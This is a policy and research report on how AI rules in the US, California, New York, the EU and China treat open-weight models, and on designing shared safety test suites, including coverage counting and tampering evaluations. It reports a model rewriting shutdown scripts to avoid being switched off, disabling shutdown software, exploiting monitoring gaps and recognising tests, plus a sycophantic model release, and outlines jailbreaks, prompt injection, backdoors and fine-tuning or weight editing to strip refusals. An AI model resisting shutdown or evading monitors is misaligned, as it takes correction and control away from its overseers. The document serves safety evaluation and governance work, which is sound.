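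The task force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk that will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it left the exemption for open models as it was.

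### What California and New York require

State law goes further than federal policy because it creates enforceable duties, though mainly duties to disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Neither of the two hypothetical models in the previous section would qualify, because even the larger one used less than a third of California's threshold.

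The main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a limit that PYMNTS's *AI Regulation Gains Momentum With California’s New Law* highlighted when the governor signed the bill. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a company has to publish a framework that explains how it:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them
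- uses the results when it decides whether to release a model
- uses outside evaluators
- applies safeguards and checks that they work

The developer must then follow its own framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators took part. The state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation.

Like Article 55, SB 53 doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should prevent a release. A company complies as long as it discloses its approach and keeps to it. But the law makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a company has skipped a type of test, such as hostile fine-tuning.

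These duties are almost the same for open-weight models. The law counts making a model available for others to use, modify or copy as deployment, which includes publishing the weights. One exception is that companies have to describe how they protect weights from theft only while the weights are unreleased. The law also limits the argument, often made by open-weight developers, that a release adds little to what people can already find elsewhere. A company can disregard dangerous information that is publicly available in a similar form only if the source isn't another AI model of this kind, so it can't excuse a model's answers merely by pointing out that another open model gives the same ones.

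The revenue limit matters more because it exempts a start-up that trains a frontier model and publishes the weights from the duty to have a framework, even if the model is as dangerous as one from a much larger company. The start-up still has to publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have tied the release of both open and closed models directly to test results. Amendments in 2026 removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's SB 53, with the same thresholds for computation and revenue. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives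 them 15 days. Penalties in New York are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Neither law exempts open-weight models or requires a specific set of tests.

### Two California bills that changed

In 2026 California lawmakers amended two other bills that open-source developers had criticised. Neither bill concerns safety testing, but both were drafted on the assumption that a developer controls its product after release.

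The first dispute concerned a 2025 law that requires operating system providers to ask users their age when they set up an account. Volunteers maintain many versions of the open-source system Linux, often without central user accounts. Lawmakers responded with AB 1856. Its revised definition of an operating system provider excludes anyone who distributes the software under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it (Slater, 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 on 26 August and the Assembly 69 to 0 the next day, after which it needed only the governor's signature (CyberInsider, 2026).

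SB 1000 amends a law that requires AI developers to embed hidden labels in the images, video and audio their systems generate. The bill would have made developers revoke the licence of anyone who modified a system so that it no longer complied. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, circulated a template letter accusing the companies of deliberately misunderstanding those licences.

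Amendments made on 9 June softened the clause. According to *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a blog post about the version before the Assembly in August, the duty to revoke applied only to an "identifiable" licensee. Under a new paragraph, developers don't have to monitor or investigate what licensees do with a system. The bill became law on 30 September (CalMatters, 2026).

The August version still required labels to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". According to the blog post, an open-weight developer can't guarantee this, because someone who has the weights can often remove the labelling step in an afternoon. The bill qualified the requirement with "to the extent it is technically feasible", but didn't specify whether that excuses open-weight developers entirely. A safety law that required irremovable safeguards would have the same problem.

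Slater concludes that a developer's duties should depend on what it knows and controls. This is a good argument against making the publisher of a model police everyone who downloads it, but not against testing before release, when the developer still has sole control of the weights and can retrain them as an attacker would.

### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could replace these state rules. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft proposed a national framework for AI that would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Critics of federal legislation quoted in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* warned of a gap if state laws stopped applying before the federal rules began. If SB 53 were among the laws affected, the largest open-weight developers could have no enforceable disclosure duties during that gap.

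The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them. The bill's definition of deployment includes giving people access to a model outside the developer's custody, which would cover publishing the weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Of the American rules and proposals described here, this bill comes closest to a shared set of evaluations for open and closed models, but it hasn't become law.

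OpenAI has proposed its own federal framework, with evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan for presenting these as a list of duties when they form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For instance, reports can't be comparable until someone has decided which tests every company runs and what state the model is in when tested. Otherwise, a company that tested only the released version of an open-weight model could look safer than one that also removed the safeguards and reported the results.

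### China's binding rules

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file information about its algorithms with the authorities. The rules don't apply to an organisation that develops a model without offering it as a service to the Chinese public.

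Publishing weights therefore does not trigger the assessment by itself. DeepSeek has to comply for its chatbot, as does a Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on DeepSeek's weights. But a laboratory that only uploaded a model for others to download would have a good argument that the measures didn't apply to it.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a Chinese technical document from 2024, lists 31 risks and requires each provider to prepare at least 2,000 test questions that cover them. Evaluators draw at least 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The provider must also prepare a set of questions that the service should refuse and a set of harmless questions that it should answer. The service must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. A national standard that took effect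 in November 2025 kept this general approach.

China's testing rules are closer in form to a shared suite than anything in the EU's AI Act or American law, because every provider works from the same list of risks and the same pass marks. But each provider writes its own questions, so two services that both score 92% may not have passed equally hard tests. The listed risks include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of other people's rights, and have little to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

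The tests also suit hosted services better than open weights, because a provider can meet the standard partly with keyword filters and other external guardrails. Passing therefore shows little about how the model behaves without them, and nothing about what it could do after hostile fine-tuning.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but doesn't specify tests for model developers.

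### Chinese guidance and voluntary frameworks

State guidance covers severe risks and open models in more depth. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, discusses misuse of AI for weapons and loss of human control. It also warns that flaws in an open base model can spread to the products built on it. The framework is advisory, so a developer can publish weights without following it.

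Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the more detailed *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. Under the framework, developers should set "red lines", which a model must not cross, and "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings. A model below both is in the green zone, where routine procedures are enough. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and authorisation before deployment, and one in the red zone should not go into use until its developer has reduced the risk. The risks covered include help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale persuasion, and AI that escapes human control.

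The laboratory also tested leading models under the framework and reported that none had crossed a red line. This shows that different companies' models can go through one common procedure. But following the framework is voluntary, and it is too general to specify how hard a developer must try to remove a model's safeguards before assigning the model to a zone. Concordia's later framework with Z.AI, by Tse and colleagues, goes further by calling for tests under hostile fine-tuning.

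On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The announcement itself doesn't create a testing duty, but binding rules may follow. Standards for the whole life cycle could apply to development and the publication of weights, which the current rules for public services largely don't cover.

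| Rule | Trigger | Tests required | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US June order and August framework (voluntary) | State-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Government review, up to 30 days, with a classified hacking benchmark | Reportedly exempt |
| US September accord (voluntary) | Company signs and develops frontier models | Company's own controls, checked by an outside auditor | No separate regime |
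| California SB 53 (in force) | Over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Company chooses and discloses its assessments | Covered |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Company chooses and discloses its assessments | Covered |
| China's Interim Measures and supporting standard (measures binding) | Public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment, mainly of content, with pass marks | Covered when used in such a service |
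| Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory framework (voluntary) | Developer adopts it | Tests of severe risks against yellow and red lines | Can be applied to them |

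## What a shared suite must cover and how coverage is counted

The European and American rules leave the choice of tests to the provider, and China's pass marks mostly concern what a chatbot may write. A shared suite would need a common list of risks and a way to count how much of the list each provider has tested. Several organisations have drawn up such lists, and they largely agree about the harm people could do with a model, but much less about which flaws in the model itself should be tested.

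### Harms and weaknesses

The dangers regulators discuss most are harms to third parties. An attacker might use a model to break into a computer network, make a chemical or biological weapon, or manipulate large numbers of people. Regulators usually include loss of control as well, although there the model causes harm without anyone directing it. DeepSeek's risk policy, published on 3 December 2026, defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that the definition includes self-replication, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

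Other dimensions are weaknesses that mainly put the model's own users at risk:

- **Hidden backdoors.** Someone has trained the model to misbehave, but only when the input contains a particular trigger.
- **Prompt injection.** An attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, and the model follows them when a user asks it to read the page.
- **Data leakage.** The model reveals personal information from its training data or from documents it has access to.
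- **Insecure code.** The model writes programs that attackers can easily break into.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it would normally refuse, belong to both groups because they exploit a weakness in the model and people often use them to get help causing harm.

Publishing the weights lets more outsiders look for such weaknesses, as Tse and colleagues point out, but makes them harder to fix.

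### Where the lists agree

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The EU's Code of Practice lists nearly the same four risks, though DeepSeek was not among the Code's first signatories. The clearest difference is that the Code also lists radiological and nuclear weapons.

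The table compares these two lists with two existing suites. One is Concordia AI's monitoring platform, as of its 2025 launch. The other is an academic suite that Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) describe in *aiXamine*.

| Dimension | EU Code | DeepSeek's policy | Concordia AI's platform | aiXamine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, as two domains | No |
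| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Not named | No | No |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data leakage | Not named | Not named | No | Yes |
| Insecure code | Not named | Not named | No | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Not named | Not named | No | No dedicated test |
| Hidden backdoors | Not named | Not named | No | No |

A signatory of the Code can't ignore risks marked "not named", because it still has to look for other systemic risks. But nothing in the table guarantees a test for backdoors, which are probably the hardest weakness for a user to find.

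Loss of control is more contested than the table suggests. Tse and colleagues deliberately left it out of the risks they identify for open-weight models because they found no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes it worse. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published the same month, gives some reason to doubt this. The model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. For open weights, the result without guardrails is the one that matters. The model often recognised this kind of test as a test, so neither figure is a good estimate of what it would do in ordinary use. But the gap between them is large enough to justify keeping loss of control on the list.

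A suite that covered both harms and weaknesses would have at least eight dimensions, counting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one. Tests for harms have the stronger claim to be compulsory before release, because the harms fall on people who never chose to use the model. A firm that wants to use a model for programming can first test the security of the code the model writes. But it can't test for backdoors without knowing the trigger, so there is a good case for making the provider responsible for those too.

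### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform applies the same tests to models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It initially covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

In each domain, a model gets a Capability Score for what it can do and a Safety Score for how well it refuses harmful requests or behaves safely. For cyberattacks, the capability tests include multiple-choice questions about hacking (WMDP-Cyber) and exercises in which the model must break into a system and find hidden text (CyBench). The safety tests include harmful questions that the model should refuse and StrongReject, a benchmark that uses 31 jailbreak methods. Loss of control is harder to test directly, so the platform relies partly on MASK, a test of honesty, since a dishonest model might misrepresent its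 abilities or intentions.

The platform combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which is highest for capable models with weak safeguards. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

The same report shows why a suite has to specify the tests as well as the dimensions. Two of its benchmarks measure whether models refuse harmful questions about biology. On SciKnowEval, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the questions, but on SOSBench-Bio only 15% did. A provider required only to "test biological safeguards" would have reason to choose SciKnowEval, because high refusal rates are more common on it.

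The Risk Index is less suited to open-weight models than to hosted ones. A high Safety Score lowers the index, but attackers can train the refusals out of a downloaded model. A highly capable open-weight model that refuses harmful requests could therefore get a reassuringly low index that understates its risk soon after release. The Capability Score is a better measure of the worst-case risk from such a model.

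### aiXamine

aiXamine, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, concentrates on weaknesses. It has 46 tests in nine groups, which it calls services: hallucination, code security, safety alignment, over-refusal (declining harmless requests), jailbreaks, deliberately altered wording, unfamiliar styles of writing, privacy, and fairness. Deniz and colleagues ran it on 121 open and closed models.

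The privacy tests include prompting a model to reproduce email addresses from the public email archive of Enron, a collapsed energy company. For code security, the model writes some programs from scratch and completes others that may already contain unsafe parts. The researchers convert every result to a common scale and average the results in each service to get its score.

No model leads on everything. GPT-5 had the highest overall score but came behind another model on each of the services shown here:

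| Model | Jailbreaks | Privacy | Safety alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 69.4 | 95.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 91.1 | 97.5 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 76.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 70.5 | 80.8 | 99.3 | 75.1 |

The overall score gives every service equal weight, which few users would do. Deniz and colleagues recalculated it for six kinds of user, including a hospital that cares most about accuracy and privacy. Among the top 15 models, 27% of the pairwise rankings reversed from one kind of user to another, and GPT-4o moved up to 13 places. A shared suite should therefore report each dimension separately. According to 赵, DeepSeek's policy is already to grade a model in each risk domain and not to use its overall ranking.

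Weaknesses also don't track a model's general ability the way dangerous capabilities tend to. Privacy got noticeably worse between generations in five of the seven model families the researchers compared. In the families where they compared sizes, the overall score rose steeply up to about four billion parameters and then mostly levelled off. A threshold based on training computation, such as the EU's 10^25 operations, is therefore a poor way to decide which models need testing for weaknesses, and many popular small models fall far below it.

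aiXamine can't stand in for a suite of dangerous-capability tests, because it doesn't measure how much a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Its comparisons between open and closed models also need care. The researchers tested closed models through APIs with the providers' content filters switched on, and ran the open models on their own machines. That is a fair comparison for someone choosing a model to use, but it mixes the quality of the model with the quality of the filters.

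### Counting coverage

A dimension in one model state makes a cell, and coverage is a simple fraction:

coverage = cells tested to the required standard ÷ cells required

Suppose a suite has four dimensions and three model states, so it requires 12 cells. A provider fills five of them:

| Dimension | With guardrails | Without guardrails | After hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tested | Tested | – |
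| Chemical and biological weapons | Tested | Tested | – |
| Harmful manipulation | – | – | – |
| Loss of control | Tested | – | – |

Its coverage is 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. That figure doesn't show that the provider never tested for manipulation. The provider also never tested the model after hostile fine-tuning, which is a more serious omission for an open-weight model.

Setting a higher target doesn't solve the problem. In the four-dimension suite, the provider could reach 75% by filling every cell except the three for manipulation, or 67% without doing any hostile fine-tuning. With eight dimensions, it could skip one entirely and still reach 88%.

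A better rule would set a minimum for each dimension, such as tests in at least two of the three states, one of which must be hostile fine-tuning. A provider that did only the minimum would fill eight cells and also have 67% coverage, but it would have tested every dimension under hostile fine-tuning, the state that matters most for open weights.

The coverage percentage also depends on how the suite divides the risks. Concordia AI treats chemistry and biology as separate domains, while DeepSeek combines them. Suppose a provider tests only biology, in all three states. If the suite combines the two domains and accepts biology tests alone, the provider can claim three of 12 cells, or 25%. If it separates them, the same tests fill three of 15 cells, or 20%, and the missing chemistry tests become visible. Broad domains make it easier to hide a gap, so a suite that uses them has to specify what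 each must include.

Concordia AI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro on five dimensions (cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control), with and without guardrails. If it tested every dimension in both states, it covered ten cells, one for each combination of dimension and state. A suite that also required testing after hostile fine-tuning would have 15 cells, so coverage would be 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. Concordia couldn't have covered the other five cells through the API it used.

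Filled cells can also go out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests after a material change to a model's training data, training method, architecture, available tools or method of release. On that view, a company that tests a model for its own website and later decides to publish the weights can't count all its cells as still filled.

### What coverage leaves out

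Coverage doesn't measure whether a model is safe. A provider could fill all 12 cells, for 100% coverage, and find in every one that its model is dangerous. Another provider might fill only five cells and get a good result in each. If the two published only the proportion of tests they passed, the less thorough provider would look better. Providers therefore have to publish both their coverage and the result in each cell.

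Test quality is a separate matter, and the phrase "to the required standard" has to cover most of it. A single easy test shouldn't be enough to fill a cell. In aiXamine's jailbreak tests, the gap between a model's best and worst categories averaged 47 points, so a provider that tried only one style of jailbreak would learn little about the others. Even a well-designed test can fail if the model recognises it as a test, as DeepSeek V4 Pro often did, or looks up the answer. Concordia AI checked its logs for both problems, and a shared standard should require the same checks.

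The EU Code sets some quality requirements, including the rules on elicitation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has separate headings for the testers' qualifications, their resources, the choice of evaluations and how rigorously they are run. These are sensible things to check before counting a cell as filled, but they concern the process more than which test to run.

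Under its policy, DeepSeek considers three things for each risk: what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. As 刘 explains, a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so poses a different risk from one that has that tendency. A cell for loss of control should probably require tests of both ability and inclination. For cyberattacks and weapons, an open model's inclination matters much less, because the attacker can change it.

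### Why suites for hosted models don't transfer

Many existing tests measure a hosted service, and guardrails can account for much of the result. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's assessment, but Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and its fee didn't depend on the outcome. When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the dimension. Guardrails improved its resistance to attacks by 18 to 47 points, but the downloaded weights don't have this protection.

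Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five dimensions. But it warned that the model's weak resistance to jailbreaks could make it risky to deploy, especially as open weights. A suite that measured only capability would miss this risk, at least for people who use the model as released.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separates a model's own refusals from requests that the hosting service blocks. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 all scored between about 76% and 79% for hazardous knowledge, but their defence scores were 94.3, 73.3 and 95.8 respectively. Almost none of the requests to V4-Pro and few of those to Kimi K3 failed at the hosting service, so those two defence scores mostly reflect the models' own behaviour. That makes them more relevant to open weights than a score that depends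 on filters. But both scores are for unmodified models, and a little hostile fine-tuning could remove Kimi K3's advantage over V4-Pro.

The rules for interpreting the results don't transfer well to open models either. Concordia AI's general framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory assumes that a provider can respond to a worrying result by checking users' identities, filtering API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy the model. Tse and colleagues wrote a separate framework for open weights largely because a provider loses these options once it publishes the weights. They conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. A suite can still use the same hacking exercises for both, but it must test open models in additional states and set different limits for acceptable results.

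### What standards bodies have produced

No standards body appears to have issued a complete suite of this kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has come closest to drafting general rules for testing. Its guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't regulate AI companies.

The names in recent federal documents can be confusing because President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is therefore its old overview page on AI, updated that month. The page lists testing, evaluation and the development of standards among NIST's tasks. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

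The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, has commented on several NIST projects. In September 2024 it responded to AI 800-1, a draft guideline on managing the misuse of powerful models. A year later it commented on the outline of a draft standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. In March 2026 it answered CAISI's request for information about the security of AI agents, the project closest to prompt injection. These projects are useful groundwork, but a provider couldn't use them to work out which 12 cells to fill.

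Britain is at a similar stage. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offered to work with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", but said it wasn't trying to impose requirements on them.

The international bodies ISO and IEC have concentrated on how organisations manage risk. Their 2023 standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system. The older IEC/ISO 31010, which Tse and colleagues cite, covers general methods for identifying and assessing risks. A provider could follow both without running any particular test for dangerous capabilities. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have mainly worked on standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than on evaluating general-purpose models under Article 55.

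China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has recommended that open-source developers and communities work together more closely to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. These recommendations are more about how developers should act than what tests should cover.

### Does a fixed list go out of date?

The main objection to a shared suite is that any fixed list of tests will become outdated, and that providers will then run it as a formality without learning much. There is good evidence that individual tests become outdated. In Concordia AI's first report, the best score on one test of exploiting software vulnerabilities had risen from 55.4 to 91.7 within a year, which left little room to distinguish later models. A model may also score well because public test questions were in its training data.

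Average scores on widely used safety tests had reached 97.5% in one suite and at least 99% in another. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on new harmful prompts generated from records of real AI incidents. The models' new ranking had essentially no relation to their old one, with a correlation of −0.016 on a scale where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order.

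The old tests' age was only part of the problem. The old ranking averaged nine tests, seven of which measured whether a model refused harmful requests and two whether its answers contained offensive language. When the researchers used only the seven refusal tests, the correlation rose to 0.670. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from averaging different kinds of measures, which a suite can avoid by reporting each kind of result separately. But the old tests also hid real differences between models. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the smallest handled 93.8% of the new harmful prompts safely and the largest only 85.5%, while the old tests showed a gap of just 1.1 points.

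Maintainers can deal with ageing tests by publishing a suite in numbered versions, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory does with the tests that accompany its risk framework. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, describe version 1.5, which covers 13 models, seven of them open. They updated five of the suite's seven risk areas, added 17 scenarios to its hacking tests, and explained the reasons for the update. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, likewise calls its minimum standard for safeguards "Version 1.0" and plans to revise it. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, stress that a system can meet this standard and still be insecure. Any fixed list should carry this warning, because a provider that treats the minimum as proof of safety is doing what the objection predicts.

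New versions of the suite make it harder to compare models over time, since a score of 80 on version 1 may not mean the same as 80 on version 2. The usual solution is to run the new version on older models too. This is easier with open-weight models, because their original weights remain available, while the provider of a closed model can withdraw it.

Keeping the questions secret also helps, but it makes a suite harder to share. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses 17 benchmarks whose questions are kept private so that they don't end up in training data. A provider can't run a secret test itself, so someone else has to test the model before release, as the US government does with its classified benchmark. A suite could combine public tests that providers run during development with a smaller secret set for outside evaluators.

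A suite also needs open-ended testing, in which people look for problems without a script, because new versions and secret questions won't reveal a risk that nobody has thought to list. Gray Swan runs public competitions for this purpose and uses the successful attacks in its later tests. Open-ended testing could count as a separate required item, with a minimum time and a written account of what the testers tried.

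The search is of little use if the provider can ignore the results. OpenAI, for example, released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts. A shared suite should therefore require the provider to investigate such warnings and record its response before publishing the weights.

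## Testing a model that others can change

If a model scores badly on a dangerous task, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and refuse to share it. A test of the model as released often can't tell the two apart. The difference matters for open weights because an attacker can remove the refusals and keep the knowledge. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy West Point, argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and that the critical variable within this limit is which requests the model complies with. The article treats guardrails as the fairest basis for judging a model, which is reasonable for a hosted model, but a provider of open weights has to find out what the model can do without them.

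Researchers test how a model behaves after others change it by running tampering evaluations, in which they deliberately modify its weights or internal workings and then measure what it can and will do. OpenAI accepted in its gpt-oss model card that the tests should include "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". These tests are useful for closed models too. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of jailbreaks that the testers had held back. A tampering test can therefore give some warning of jailbreaks that nobody has tried on the model yet.

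### Which states to test

Testing the model without its external guardrails is the least expensive addition to an evaluation, because the provider only has to switch off the filters and monitors and run the same tests again. The results show how the downloaded weights behave before anyone changes them. DeepSeek has committed to run these repeat tests in all four of its risk domains before it publishes a model's weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

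In Concordia AI's shutdown tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote scripts in 40% of cases without guardrails and 12% with them, which shows how much guardrails can matter. A month before Concordia's report, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese AI-safety group found DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring. Concordia also found that V4 Pro had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. The rewriting is therefore more a bad sign about the model's tendencies than evidence that it could escape control today.

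The model often recognised the test, so the 40% figure could be too high or too low. Recognising the test may have led the model to behave better than usual, or it may have led the model to act out a scenario it treated as artificial.

Testers can get closer to what a malicious user would have by removing the model's refusals. They can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance, or edit the weights directly to suppress refusals, which requires no training. Many attackers won't need to do either, because they can download a version that someone else has already altered. A pilot study in CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no guardrails on such versions. Testing small and medium-sized models this way takes few resources, but very large ones need a lot of hardware. The provider also has to guard the altered copy of a very large model, at least until it publishes the original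 weights.

Further training on dangerous tasks can teach a model new abilities, which removing its refusals doesn't do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss on biology tasks with web browsing and on hacking exercises in a coding environment. This is probably the most expensive state to test, because the provider needs specialists to choose the tasks and judge the answers. Testing it can also reveal abilities that the other tests miss. Casper and colleagues point out that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, can significantly improve on its advertised performance.

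A model can also help with a dangerous task by using documents supplied to it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that had learned nothing about biological threats still answered questions about them effectively when the researchers gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. Human experts search the web better than novices, and the same may be true of models, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. A provider that has filtered biology out of the training data therefore can't assume that its model is harmless, and has to test it with relevant documents as well.

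The equivalent for hacking is to give the model tools and a network to attack. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. Running such a test on an open model can be cheap, as AISI's cost estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro shows. Most of the expense probably comes from having experts build the network, so providers have good reason to share one.

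The remaining states come from ordinary adaptation. People compress models to run on cheaper hardware, by storing the weights less precisely or deleting some of them. They also merge two or more models by combining their weights. Casper and colleagues list all of these among the changes known to impair a model's safety, although most research on tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning. Testing a compressed version shows whether the safeguards survive a change that many harmless users will make. Each version is easy to produce, but there are many of them, and each needs its own tests. A suite could reasonably require tests of the one or two most common forms of compression and leave out merging, since a provider can't know which other models people will use.

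Attackers can also combine these changes. Five changes (no guardrails, no refusals, further training, tools and documents, and compression or merging) make 31 possible combinations, so a suite with four dimensions would have 124 cells, and few providers could fill them all. A more practical suite would require tests of the released model and of one worst-case version, with the guardrails and refusals removed, some dangerous training added and tools supplied. If the worst-case version was dangerous, the provider could test the changes separately to find which one was responsible.

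### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer a simple way to measure how much danger a model's safeguards conceal:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the effective dangerous capability after someone removes the safeguards minus the capability before.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The toolkit also takes whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so it gets an answer even from a model that would have refused. The compliance rate comes from a different set of 1,111 openly dangerous requests. An automated grader judges whether the model complied with each one.

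A better test would be to give the model realistic dangerous requests and have experts check whether its instructions would work. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be a security risk. They multiply the two simpler scores instead.

Suppose a model answers 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and complies with 10% of the dangerous requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. After testers remove its safeguards, it answers 59% correctly and complies with 95% of the requests, which gives 0.59 × 0.95 = 0.56. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.50. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the change made the model slightly less dangerous.

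Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from one billion to 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples and, separately, by editing the weights. The table shows the product of their accuracy and compliance rates for biology. The last column uses the method that produced the higher score. Some gaps differ by 0.01 from those calculated from the other columns because of rounding.

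| Llama model | As released | After harmful fine-tuning | After weight editing | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 3.2, 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 3.1, 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 3.1, 70 billion | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 3.3, 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 3.1, 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | Not tested | 0.65 |

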